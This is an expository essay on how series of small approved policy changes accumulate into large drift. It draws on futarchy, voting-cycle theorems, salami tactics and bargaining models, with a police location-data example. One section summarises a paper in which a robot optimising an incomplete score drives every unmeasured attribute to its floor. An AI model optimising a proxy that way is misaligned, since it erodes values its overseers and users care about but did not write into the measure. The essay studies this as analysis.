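# Cumulative drift: how small approved policy changes add up, and how to contain them

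## What a limit on each change promises, and what it leaves open

Cumulative drift is the distance between current policy and a fixed earlier version, after a series of changes approved one at a time. It can arise in any institution that reviews each change separately, such as a legislature amending a statute or a company revising a product's settings. Reviewers compare each proposal with the rule then in force. If nobody also compares the result with the rule from ten years earlier, policy can end up far from where it began even though no reviewer approved a large change.

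A per-change cap looks as if it should prevent this drift. It limits how far one approved change may move policy from where it stands at that moment. For example, a town council might let its transport office alter the parking charge by no more than ten cents at a time.

The case for a cap rests partly on forecasting. Most knowledge of a policy's effects comes from the policy as it is now or has recently been, so a forecaster can predict the effects of a small change with some confidence and those of a large change with very little. Suppose that welfare depends smoothly on one policy number and that the forecaster knows only the slope at its present value. The forecast for a step of size *s* is then off by roughly half the curvature times *s* squared, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. If the institution takes a half-step, measures the slope again, and then takes another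 half-step, the two errors add up to about half the error of the single jump. Without the second measurement, two half-steps carry the same error as one whole step.

A cap also limits the harm one mistake can do. If the council approves a bad proposal, the charge has moved by only ten cents, and the council can see the result and reverse the change. This protection depends on harm growing gradually with the size of a change, an assumption that is often true but sometimes badly wrong. A reservoir, for example, can rise an inch at a time without trouble until it reaches the top of the dam. The protection also depends on changes being as easy to reverse as to make. Sometimes they are harder to reverse, which is called a ratchet effect.

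Both arguments are about a single step. They apply equally to the first step and the fortieth, because the cap limits how far each step can move from the policy in force at the time.

### Futarchy and decision markets

The problem is easiest to see in an approval process that runs by formula, with no committee member who might worry about the total and speak up. The economist Robin Hanson designed such a process for governments and named it futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) describes a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators in decision markets determine which policies should raise it. A decision market prices an outcome conditional on adopting a proposal and on rejecting it. Let N be the new policy, Q the status quo (the policy in force when the proposal comes up for decision), and W measured welfare,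 scaled to lie between zero and one. In one market, people trade an asset that pays W dollars if N becomes law, and they pay for it with a fraction of an asset that pays one dollar if N becomes law. Both assets are worthless if N fails, so a trader need consider only the cases in which N passes, and the going fraction estimates E[W|N], expected welfare given N. A second market similarly estimates E[W|Q]. Under the basic rule in Hanson's short manifesto, *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare.

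The status quo stays in place if a market fails to open or the two prices stay close together. The designers must decide how far apart counts as "clearly" apart. This sets an adoption margin, the minimum predicted gain that a proposal must show before it replaces the status quo. Hanson's illustrative figure is a price difference of at least twice the bid-ask spreads (the gaps between the best buying and selling offers), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. Substantial trials are recent; in *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson dates them to 25 years after he invented the idea. MetaDAO, a blockchain organisation, decides proposals this way, using the price of its own token in place of welfare, and its margin is simpler. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading normally lasts three days, and the average "pass" price must end at least 3 percent above the average "fail"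 price. An adoption margin sets a minimum for the predicted gain but does not limit the size of the change itself. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut a project's token rewards by 70 percent, with a pass threshold of 3 percent.

In practice, a margin and a cap conflict. Small changes have small expected gains, and market prices are noisy, so a margin wide enough to keep out the noise will also block many capped proposals. Hanson considers a version of this problem, that most decisions cannot detectably affect national welfare, and answers that "many small changes added together can have large impact". He suggests proposing a general policy for all stadium decisions instead of a single stadium. That policy would assign each stadium to a lower-level regime with a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or the stadium's profits.

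This suggestion only partly helps with drift. Speculators who price the general policy have to forecast all the decisions that will follow from it, so someone has at least considered their total effect. But a proposer whose steps each clear the margin doesn't need to bundle them, and once a narrower regime exists, its decisions are approved using a measure that leaves out even more. Hanson would also let speculators loosen the margin. If the basic rule requires a price difference to last a year, they could approve a regime that requires only a week. The stricter rule stays in force above that regime and can be used to cancel it, but someone has to propose doing so. An auditor should therefore check whether the cap and the margin can be changed through the process they restrain.

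Futarchy as Hanson describes it has no general cap on the size of a change. The paper lists thirty-three objections, including "This Is Too Big A Change All At Once", and Hanson answers that speculators should count the cost of disrupting established processes too quickly when they estimate a proposal's effects. A reform that would wreck working arrangements would then have lower expected welfare and fail. He adds that the rule "allows for any status quo and any rate of change". A nation could keep its whole political system, amend its constitution only to let policy change through speculative markets, and then move as fast as speculators think appropriate for welfare as its representatives have defined it.

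This answer seems right about speed, provided that the welfare measure captures disruption, but it does much less to limit drift. Disruption depends largely on the size of the step, so each step in a series of tiny ones causes very little, and speculators who price every step correctly will still let the whole series through. Futarchy has a partial defence, because W can cover many future years. Traders who expect one approval to lead to harmful later ones have reason to mark it down now, but only if W records those harms.

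Hanson's scenario for a central bank limits the size of each change but not the total. Each week three markets, "up", "down" and "same", estimate the outcome if the interest rate rises by one unit, falls by one unit or stays put. The bank moves the rate if "up" or "down" trades consistently above "same", so a year of upward decisions would add fifty-two units. The suggested outcome measure is a sum over forty quarters of growth minus unemployment minus inflation, and it also subtracts the absolute size of each quarter's changes in the bank's settings. This penalizes movement in either direction, but adds no penalty for being far from the starting rate. For interest rates this is probably fine, because, as Hanson notes, people broadly agree that those few statistics cover most of what they want from monetary policy. A rate that has climbed too high will therefore lower the measure, and "down"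 should start to trade above "same".

### Measuring how far policy has moved

A series of changes needs a few more terms than a single change does. A baseline is the state, real or hypothetical, with which someone compares a change or a series of changes. Net displacement is the distance from start to end, and path length is the sum of the sizes of all steps taken on the way. Here are two possible histories of the council's parking charge, in cents:

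- Steady climb: 100 → 110 → 120 → 130. Net displacement 30, path length 30.
- Back and forth: 100 → 110 → 100 → 110. Net displacement 10, path length 30.

Each arrow represents a change of ten cents, so both histories comply with the cap at every step. An official who checked only the size of each change could not tell them apart.

If the policy takes the values x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, net displacement is |xₙ − x₀| and path length is |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|. Net displacement can never exceed path length, and the two are equal when every step goes the same way. A per-change cap limits each term of the sum, but it limits the sum itself only if something else limits the number of terms.

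Cumulative drift equals net displacement when the baseline is the starting point. An auditor who measured the steady climb from its second value, 110, would report a drift of 20 cents instead of 30. Both figures are correct, so a report of drift is close to useless unless it states the baseline.

Drift can also be a series of small improvements. A town that has spent thirty years making its junctions slightly safer has drifted far from its old street plan, to everyone's benefit. One could even argue that nobody needs to watch the total change. If W captured everything people value and traders forecast it correctly, each approved step would leave the country better off than it would otherwise have been, and a series of such steps could not leave it worse off than when it started. Hanson argues similarly in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, where a critic asks how anyone could trace the effect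 of a particular policy when several are in force. Hanson replies that nobody needs to, because standard decision theory requires only a comparison of the options at each decision.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on two suppositions. On the measure, Hanson concedes that speculators can raise measured welfare by raising the error between measured and real welfare, and that the harm could be greater where policies can easily move that error "in a consistent direction". He replies that firms face similar problems whenever they tie a manager's pay to a crude statistic, and that any other way of learning from crude welfare measures runs the same risk. Both points are fair, but a long series of small steps along one dimension is the kind of policy that moves the error in a consistent direction.

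The forecasts are also in dispute. The essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* holds that traders must price welfare conditional on approval, which can differ from the welfare caused by approval. Policies that signal that a country is in good condition would then win even if they do harm. Hanson's paper treats this as a distortion that appears when the people deciding know more than the traders, and proposes to remove it by letting insiders trade or by putting the market estimates directly in control. The essay claims that the bias survives even full rationality and perfect institutions, so futarchy is bound to fail. Drift is a concern even if that claim is too strong, because a slight bias accumulates over a long series of changes if it always favours the same direction, while independent errors partly cancel.

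The problem with harmful drift is that it leads to a result that nobody approved and that people might have refused if it had been proposed all at once.

### An example: how long police may keep location data

Suppose a law lets police keep location data for 30 days. Decision markets determine whether proposals to change this period are approved. Each approved change can lengthen the period by at most 10 percent of its current length, so the first could extend it to 33 days. Up to four changes a year are possible. The welfare measure counts solved crimes but not privacy.

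Investigators with a longer record to search will occasionally solve a case they would otherwise have had to drop. As long as traders expect this, and the expected gain exceeds the adoption margin, each extension passes. The loss of privacy from three more days may well be slight, but it doesn't affect any price, whatever its size.

Hanson's design has remedies for such a gap. Representatives could add privacy to the welfare measure, and he sees no reason to omit an important value just because the available measures of it are noisy. A constitution could let courts strike down policies that violate stated rights. His fuller version of the basic rule also adds a veto, under which a proposal fails if prices in another market clearly indicate that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it after some delay, such as a year. A trader who expects them to notice the missing privacy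 term within that year can profit by betting on it. But somebody has to notice the gap fairly soon, and an extension from 30 days to 33 is unlikely to prompt a public argument about surveillance.

A legislature that debated the matter openly might have good reasons to choose 90 days or a year. But in the example, no one ever considers whether the period should be that long, only whether one up to a tenth longer would be better than the current one. How long can the period become before anyone has to approve that length itself?

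## Calculating how far a series of small changes can go

A limit on the size of each step and a count of the steps are enough to calculate how far a policy can move. If no step is longer than *d*, the path length of *n* steps is at most *nd*. Net displacement can never exceed path length (the triangle inequality), so the policy cannot end up further than *nd* from its starting point.

If every step goes in the same direction, the total change can equal this bound. For example, a parking charge that starts at 100 cents and may change by ten cents at a time can reach 340 cents after 24 changes.

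The period in the police data example grows faster because each extension is capped at a percentage of the current length, which keeps rising. Twenty-four extensions of 10 percent multiply the period by 1.1²⁴, or about 9.85, turning 30 days into about 295. If the law had capped each extension at 10 percent of the original 30 days, 24 extensions would have reached only 102 days.

| Changes | Years, at four a year | Cap of 10 percent of the current length | Cap of three days |
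|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 44 days | 42 days |
| 12 | 3 | 94 days | 66 days |
| 24 | 6 | 295 days | 102 days |
| 40 | 10 | 1,358 days | 150 days |

In the first year the two caps look almost identical, which is probably when people would compare them.

An auditor can also work backwards from a length of L days to the number of extensions needed to reach it, which is ln(L/30) divided by ln 1.1, rounded up. For 90 days this gives 12 extensions, so the process could reach that length in three years without involving legislators, even if they think a 90-day period deserves a proper debate.

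### Steps without a common direction

The bound is a worst case. Suppose instead that each change is equally likely to lengthen the period by a tenth or to undo one such lengthening, independently of earlier changes. If a lengthening counts as +1 step and a shortening as −1, the square of the final position is the sum of *n* squares, each equal to one, plus cross-products that average out to zero. The mean squared distance from the start is therefore *n*, and the typical distance is the square root of *n*. For 24 changes that is about five steps, which would put the period near 48 days if the net change is a lengthening, or near 19 if it is a shortening. The chance that all 24 changes lengthen the period is about one in 17 million.

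Even a slight bias toward extensions eventually outweighs chance. If 60 percent of the changes are extensions, the period increases by an average of 0.2 steps per change. After 24 changes, the bias has added 4.8 steps, about as much as chance typically shifts the period in either direction. After 240 changes, the bias has added 48 steps, while the typical shift from chance is only about 15, because the effect of the bias grows with the number of changes and the effect of chance grows only with its square root.

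This gives the auditor a crude test. If at least 20 of 24 changes lengthened the period, chance is a poor explanation, because coin tosses would produce such a record less than once in a thousand tries. The test doesn't show whether the trend is good or bad, since people may have had good reasons to want a longer period.

### What optimisation does to a value left out of the measure

Decision markets are designed to select changes that raise predicted welfare, so if longer retention raises the welfare measure, each proposed extension is more likely to pass than a proposed reduction.

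*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out where such a process ends when the measure omits something people value. In the paper's model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot changes the world to raise a score that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The model represents this limit as a continuous function C, also strictly increasing in every attribute, that must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

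The robot moves the world along a continuous path, as if the cap on the size of each change had been shrunk towards zero. The only other assumption about the robot's behaviour is that it eventually brings the score as close as possible to its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

Their first theorem concerns any score that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it covers. If the world settles under such a score, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the world would not have settled.

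This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem covers the cases in which it isn't. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimisation ends at or below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough. The condition is also necessary. Without it, this guarantee of harm fails for some incomplete score and some path that optimises it.

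The condition holds if returns diminish, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the score covers only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. How far it falls depends on how low the other two attributes can go. If none of the four can drop below zero, the best possible total is 20, with five of each. Maximizing only revenue and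 engagement gives about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of 14.1, so the loss is limited to about 5.9.

In the police example, privacy is the omitted attribute. Its floor might be a permanent record of everyone's movements, and people disagree about how bad that would be. The theorems also describe only where the process ends, not when it gets there. Complete optimisation is a strong assumption for any real institution, where proposals may run out long before the measure reaches its maximum.

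The paper also examines two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Gains in a suitably chosen score would then be gains in utility, but the robot would have to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. The second is for the human to revise the score at regular intervals. This provably works for small enough moves if U is concave, C is convex, and the score covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. The robot must also reduce an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. Without that last assumption, the human can guarantee nothing better than the result of switching the robot off immediately.

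The world must also change slowly enough to stay, between revisions of the score, in the region where the current score can be trusted. A limit on the pace of change is therefore useful here, but only if somebody is revising the score.

### How many changes an adoption margin lets through

An adoption margin stops the process before measured welfare reaches its maximum, so it limits the number of changes, which a per-change cap does not. Suppose measured welfare stands at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can rise by at most R = 20 points. If each adoption adds at least *m* points, *n* adoptions add at least *nm* points. This total cannot exceed R, so at most R/m changes can pass.

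With a margin of half a point, the limit is 40 changes. This is hardly reassuring, because in the police example 40 changes could multiply the retention period by about 45, to the 1,358 days in the last row of the table.

The actual number will often be smaller, because reforms in other fields use up the same 20 points and later extensions are likely to help less. Suppose the first extension adds two points and each later one adds 10 percent less than the one before. The fourteenth then adds 0.51 points and passes, but the fifteenth adds 0.46 and fails, so the period stops growing at 114 days.

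For a policy whose cap is a fixed amount *d*, the greatest possible drift is *d* times R/m. A designer who halves the cap out of caution will be tempted to halve the margin *m* too, since smaller changes bring smaller gains. Doing both leaves the greatest possible drift unchanged, because twice as many changes can pass, each half as large.

The bound also depends on assumptions that real institutions will often violate. The first is that changes gain at least as much as predicted, because the margin applies to the predicted gain while R limits the actual gain. If traders predict half a point for changes that actually add a tenth of a point, 200 changes can pass instead of 40. If the changes add nothing, there is no limit on how many can pass.

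Worthless changes can pass even if forecast errors are unbiased. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. About 2.3 percent of worthless proposals will then appear to clear a margin of half a point, so a thousand of them would yield about 23 adoptions, none of which uses up any of the 20 points. The number of adoptions therefore depends heavily on how many proposals are made and on whether sponsors can resubmit a failed proposal until the forecast errs in their favour.

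Events outside the process can also make room for more changes. Suppose criminals adapt to each retention period, and measured welfare falls by two points a year as a result. That makes room for four more adoptions a year at half a point each, which is the most the example allows. The extensions could then continue indefinitely without any net rise in measured welfare. In general, if outside events lower the measure by a total of D points, the limit rises from R/m to (R + D)/m.

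Redefining the measure has a similar effect. Each new definition has its own room for improvement, so the limits add up, and policies adopted under one definition may be undone under the next. Yet representatives would also have to redefine the measure to add a missing value such as privacy. Some measures, such as national income, have no obvious ceiling, so nobody can say what R is for them.

### Approval by majority vote

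Many institutions vote on changes without using a score. A series of majority decisions can then produce a result that the R/m argument rules out, leaving everyone worse off by their own standards.

A hypothetical council has one member from each of three districts, and no proposal may change any district's finances by more than three dollars per resident. The first proposal gives one dollar per resident to districts A and B and takes three from C. It passes by two votes to one. The second does the same for B and C at A's expense, and the third for C and A at B's expense. After these three votes, each district has gained two dollars per resident and lost three. After 24 such votes, all within the cap, every district is eight dollars per resident worse off.

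This example depends on members who vote on each proposal as if it were the last, but the underlying instability is very general. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves the best-known result. It considers majority voting over policies that vary in at least two dimensions, where each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal policy in straight-line distance. If every policy loses to some other policy, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

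That last condition nearly always holds. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why using median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters and two dimensions, an unbeaten policy exists only if all median lines pass through a single point, which requires an unlikely degree of symmetry.

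The result does not depend on straight-line distances. McKelvey's second paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), assumes only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under those conditions, someone who controls the agenda can generally reach "virtually any point", including points that all voters like less than some alternative.

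Suppose three council members, Ana, Ben and Carla, decide how much to spend on parks and on buses. Their ideal budgets, with parks listed first, are (10, 5), (20, 5) and (15, 14), and the current budget is (15, 8).

| Budget (parks, buses) | Distance from Ana's ideal | From Ben's | From Carla's | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 8), the start | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| (15, 3) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | Ana and Ben |
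| (24, 8) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 10.8 | Ben and Carla |
| (6, 18) | 13.6 | 19.1 | 9.8 | Ana and Carla |

After three votes, all three members like the budget less than the one they started with. But each move is about twice as long as the one before (5, then 10.3, then 20.6), so a cap of six would have allowed only the first.

Feld and colleagues show that a per-change cap does help considerably to protect a voting body when there are two dimensions. They measure how far the voters are from having an unbeaten policy with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk has radius *r* and policy starts at distance *d* from its centre, *k* votes cannot take it further out than *d* + 2*kr*. To get close to that limit, an agenda setter needs proposals that swing back and forth across the space by growing amounts, as in the table, and a cap prevents this.

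In their numerical example, *r* is 1 and no proposal may move policy by more than six. From a distance of two, a single vote can move policy outward by the full two units. From ten it can add only about 0.6, and from 30 about 0.2. They suspect that in two dimensions a cap eventually stops outward movement altogether, though they did not try to prove it.

This protection disappears with more dimensions, which is why the three districts, whose finances make up three dimensions, could keep losing money in small steps. Norman Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978) proved an early version of the relevant theorems for differentiable preferences. His later *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) states the conditions more clearly, for smooth preferences over a smooth policy space. For an odd number of voters and almost all combinations of preferences, every policy loses to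 some other policy in two or more dimensions (at least when the policy space has no edges), and voting cycles pass arbitrarily close to every point in three or more. In exactly three dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and a majority path connects any two points in the same region. In four or more, there is only one region. For an even number of voters, each of these thresholds is one dimension higher.

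Feld and colleagues compare continuous paths of this kind to an infinitely severe cap on the size of each change. A legislature that votes on several independent issues therefore cannot rely on small steps to stay near its starting point.

Supermajority rules raise the thresholds. For rules that require *q* of *n* votes, *Structural instability of the core* (1986) puts the number of dimensions at which instability sets in at no more than 2*q* − *n* + 1. But Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, reports that Jeffrey Banks found a critical error in McKelvey's and Schofield's proofs of such bounds. Saari derives the exact values.

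Even where an unbeaten policy exists, the votes may never lead to it. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters, five options and a rule that three votes are needed. Four of the options defeat one another in a cycle. The fifth ties two to two with each of them, so it can neither be replaced nor replace another option. The group will choose it only if it was the status quo to begin with. Fiorina and Shepsle nonetheless thought that colleagues had overstated the damage these theorems do to the study of politics. An institution designer can agree up to a point, since the theorems establish that paths exist but not that anyone will follow them.

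To exploit such a path, an agenda setter must know every voter's preferences, and the voters must be willing to support proposals they barely prefer and must vote without looking ahead. Anglo-American parliamentary rules normally require the last vote to be between the surviving proposal and the original policy. Feld and colleagues show that under this rule the outcome cannot lie further out than *d* + 2*r*, however many amendments came before.

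*Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2002) models voters who do look ahead and anticipate how later rounds will go. Members make proposals in a known order, each successful proposal becomes the new status quo, and the policy left at the end takes effect. If the set of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the final policy is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This rules out an ending like that of the three districts.

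Requiring a majority for each change doesn't rule out a bad outcome. For some familiar kinds of distributive policy, if enough members make proposals, the last proposer is effectively a dictator. The process can leave everyone else worse off than if the group had done nothing.

*Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules* (Anesi and Bowen, 2018) models a committee that decides whether to keep trying a risky reform. Each approved policy takes effect before it becomes the next status quo. If members cannot redistribute the benefits, the committee generally fails to stop the reform at the right time, and it may never start it. So foresight combined with a moving status quo can also cause too little change.

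A single welfare score prevents voting cycles. If every adopted change must raise the same number, policy cannot return to an earlier point, because the number there is lower. A score that added up the finances of the three districts would have fallen by a dollar with each proposal, and all 24 would have failed. But the score restricts only changes in what it measures. A proposal that adds half a point to measured welfare passes even if it also reduces privacy. If each change can reduce privacy by at most *d*, the total reduction can reach *d* times R/m. If the cap applies only to the number of days and not, for example, to how many agencies may search the data, the total reduction doesn't have even that limit.

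### Whether accurate markets would price the later steps

Traders, unlike the council members, have reason to look ahead and mark down a first extension that is likely to lead to 39 harmful ones. A defender of futarchy might therefore expect the market to reject that first extension.

To see when this works, let *g* be the direct gain in measured welfare from the first step, and *H* the loss in measured welfare from later steps if they happen. Let *p₁* be the probability that they happen if the first step passes, and *p₀* the probability if it fails. Accurate traders will predict a gain of *g* − (*p₁* − *p₀*)*H*. The figures below are invented, with a direct gain of 0.6 points and a margin of 0.5.

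| Situation | p₁ | p₀ | H | Predicted gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first step makes later ones likelier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | −1.4 | Fails |
| The measure omits the harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | Passes |
| Later steps are equally likely either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | Passes |

The defender is right in the first row. An example would be an extension that pays for a large new archive, after which a ministry could lengthen the period by decree without a market test. A harmless change can even fail the market test, because prices conditional on approval also reflect what approval reveals. If only an authority keen on surveillance would approve the first extension, *p₁* will exceed *p₀* even when the extension itself has no effect.

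When the measure omits the harm, better foresight does not help and may make things worse. If later extensions would solve more crimes, H is negative, because the measure counts that benefit but not the harm. With H at −5 and the probabilities in the first row, the predicted gain of the first step rises to 2.6 points. Far-sighted traders would favour the first extension because it makes the rest more likely. The same can happen when the measure includes the harm but the harm arrives after the period it covers. Forty changes at four a year take ten years, so a measure that covers only the next five years will miss much of their effect.

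The last row is different because the market price is correct. A ministry may be set to take the later steps whatever happens to the first, or other agencies may have their own powers to take them. Rejecting the first step would then give up 0.6 points without preventing any of the later ones. Each of forty sponsors could truthfully tell the traders that their proposal has no effect on the other thirty-nine, and an accurate price for each proposal would still not show whether all forty should go ahead.

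## Salami tactics: dividing a large change into small ones

Someone using salami tactics pursues a large change through steps that are each too small to provoke effective resistance. Forty sponsors who each ask for one extension may be unconnected, or they may all work for one ministry that wants to keep location data for 1,358 days and knows that legislators would never agree to it in a single vote.

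The term comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority and the Communists won 17 percent of the vote. The Communists took power anyway, and their leader Mátyás Rákosi described how in *How we took over Hungary* (1952), a lecture to party members. They pressed the Smallholders to expel their own "reactionary" members a few at a time, beginning with 21 deputies after a mass demonstration in March 1946. They first asked for state control of the banks, and only later asked to nationalise the largest ones. Rákosi said that modest first demands kept opponents from joining forces.

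He made one exception for the state security service, which the Communists controlled completely from the day it was founded. Time's April 1952 report on his account also quoted him as saying that no armed revolt was possible while Soviet troops were in the country. Resistance was therefore very dangerous for his opponents from the start.

Who coined the phrase is uncertain. Popik's web entry *Salami Tactics* reproduces a dictionary quotation from June 1947, when people in Budapest were already joking that "Rakosi has eaten the last of the salami". Some credit Zoltán Pfeiffer, an opponent of Rakosi. Whether there was a plan at all is also disputed. In *Dark Continent*, the historian Mark Mazower (1998) treats salami tactics as a pattern that commentators imposed on events that were muddled and opportunistic at the time. Similarly, when an auditor finds a long series of steps in one direction,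 the series alone doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

### Why no single slice is worth opposing

Suppose that an opponent loses 5 units by opposing a proposal of any size, and that opposition always succeeds. A change that would harm the opponent by 20 units is then worth opposing, because opposing it saves a net 15. If the proposer divides the change into ten slices that each do 2 units of harm, the opponent loses 3 more units by opposing a slice than by accepting it. The opponent therefore lets all ten pass and loses 20 units.

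An opponent who foresees the whole series can sometimes do better, depending on whether defeating one slice ends the series. If it does, defeating a slice is worth the 5 it takes as long as at least three slices remain, since three would do harm of 6. If the proposer can come back with the next slice regardless, defeating all ten takes 50 and prevents harm of only 20, so giving way is sensible even for an opponent who knows exactly where the series leads.

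A per-change cap can make the problem worse. If the cap keeps the harm from every proposal below 5, no proposal is worth opposing, and a sponsor who would have preferred one large step has to divide it into small ones, which then pass unopposed.

Opposing even a small change takes some minimum effort, which differs between institutions. A legislator who opposes a bill must read it, find allies, and use up favours and debating time, and a one-line amendment may require almost as much of this as a long bill. Someone who opposes an agency's rule has to gather evidence, submit comments and perhaps sue, and suing over a minor rule is not much cheaper than suing over a major one.

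In a decision market, the main cost is research. Suppose the market overestimates welfare (W) under a proposal by 0.002, on Hanson's scale from zero to one. A trader who can sell 1,000 of the assets that pay W dollars will gain at most two dollars from this error, so she would lose money if her research cost five dollars. These trades count only if the proposal passes, so if her own selling defeats it, she can profit only from the market on the status quo. Someone who objects to a loss of privacy that W omits is in a worse position. The price has no error for them to correct, so to push it down they would have to sell the assets for less than they are worth, and other traders would buy them.

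Institutions can lower these costs. A public advocate who has already studied the first extension of the police retention period can oppose the second for much less. If one investigation costing 5 covers all ten slices, opposing them is worthwhile again.

### Vague limits and unpredictable resistance

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gives a different reason why small steps succeed. Most commitments are ambiguous in their details because nobody can define them exactly. His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step is clearly different from what they allowed a moment earlier.

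The same ambiguity lets a challenger test a commitment with little risk. He can call a small trespass an accident if he meets resistance and treat it as a precedent if he doesn't. Schelling notes that even people who are protective of their rights will overlook a minor wrong because litigation is expensive.

The tactic can fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He suggests that a defender who cannot respond to every violation may gain from a reputation for sometimes responding when it isn't necessary. With the figures above, an opponent who contests one slice in ten, chosen at random, spends an average of 0.5 per slice on contests. A proposer who gains 2 from each successful slice will stop if he loses more than 18 on each contested one. An institution could similarly select a few small proposals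 at random for full review, but a sponsor will rarely lose nine times as much from a rejected small proposal as he would gain from an approved one.

Another remedy is to make small violations impossible. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), explain the American troops stationed in Western Europe during the Cold War this way. They were too few to win a land war, but the Soviet Union could not have advanced without attacking them in strength, which would have removed all doubt about its intentions. A rule that police may never search location data without a warrant works similarly, because the first search without one clearly breaks it, whereas no single extension of the retention period clearly breaks a rule that retention must be "reasonable".

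### When each concession weakens the opponent

In the numerical example, the opponent can resist the tenth slice as easily as the first, but some concessions make the next one harder to refuse. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this with two states that divide a territory. In each period, state 1 chooses a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one state and lowers state 2's payoff by *c*. State 1's chance of winning increases with the territory it held in the previous period, so if state 2 accepts a loss, it will be weaker when it faces the next demand.

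Both states know all this, and state 2 gives way even though it can foresee the whole sequence. In the simplest version, state 1's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and both states are neutral towards risk. Each slice then has the size *c*(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight, between zero and one, that the states give to the next period relative to the current one. State 1 chooses the slice so that state 2's loss from it exactly offsets the benefit of postponing the cost of the war, which leaves state 2 indifferent between fighting now and fighting one period later.

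Suppose δ is 0.9 and a war costs state 2 as much as the whole territory yields in one period, so that *c* is 1. Each slice is then 1 percent of the territory, and if state 2 starts with half, it has nothing left after 50 periods. If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 would take 10 percent at once and then stop. When territory does affect strength, state 2 concedes less at a time because it knows that each concession will weaken it, but it eventually loses far more.

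Slicing stops by itself if losing territory weakens a state only slowly. Let *b* be the rate at which state 1's chance of winning rises with its share of the territory, with equal shares giving equal chances. If *b* is 0.5 and the other figures stay the same, state 1's first slice from an equal division is about 1.8 percent, later slices shrink, and its share levels off at 70 percent. Scholars of international relations call this defence dominance. If *b* is 2 (offence dominance), state 2 loses everything when state 1 starts with more than 40 percent of the territory, but when state 1 starts with less, it has to make repeated concessions and ends up with very little.

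State 2 may also refuse to concede if state 1 cannot make the slices small enough. When states care a great deal about the future, even the smallest possible concession can lose state 2 more in later bargaining than a war would. Either the status quo then persists or the states go to war. A sudden shift in power can also lead to war. If giving up one riverbank would leave state 2 almost defenceless, it may fight to keep it. Both sides would prefer a peaceful deal in which state 1 promised not to exploit its new position, but state 1 cannot make that promise binding.

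A war is very different from a dispute over a regulation, but Fearon's model helps identify the proposals that deserve the most suspicion, which are those that affect who can oppose the next proposal. Fearon himself mentions bargaining over electoral systems. An extension from 30 to 33 days leaves privacy groups about as strong as they were, but a rule that shortens the period for objections or lets the police choose the reviewers weakens them. An auditor should examine such rule changes separately, however small they are.

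The model also gives a reason to set a minimum size for proposals, the opposite of a cap. A ministry that had to ask for at least 60 more days at a time could not avoid a public argument. But the institution would then make larger mistakes, and it would probably have more open conflicts.

### Learning how much the other side will accept

A proposer who does not know how much the other side will tolerate can learn something from each acceptance. If an employer demands a little more work and nobody quits, the employer might conclude that the staff will put up with more.

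Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that this reasoning fails in a simple setting. An employer makes a demand in each period, and each worker, who has a fixed but unknown tolerance, either accepts it or leaves for good. The employer's best policy is to choose one demand at the start and repeat it. A slightly higher demand gets a little more from everyone who stays but drives away the few workers who would barely have accepted the lower one. This trade-off is the same whether or not the least tolerant workers have already left, so their departure gives the employer no reason to ask for more.

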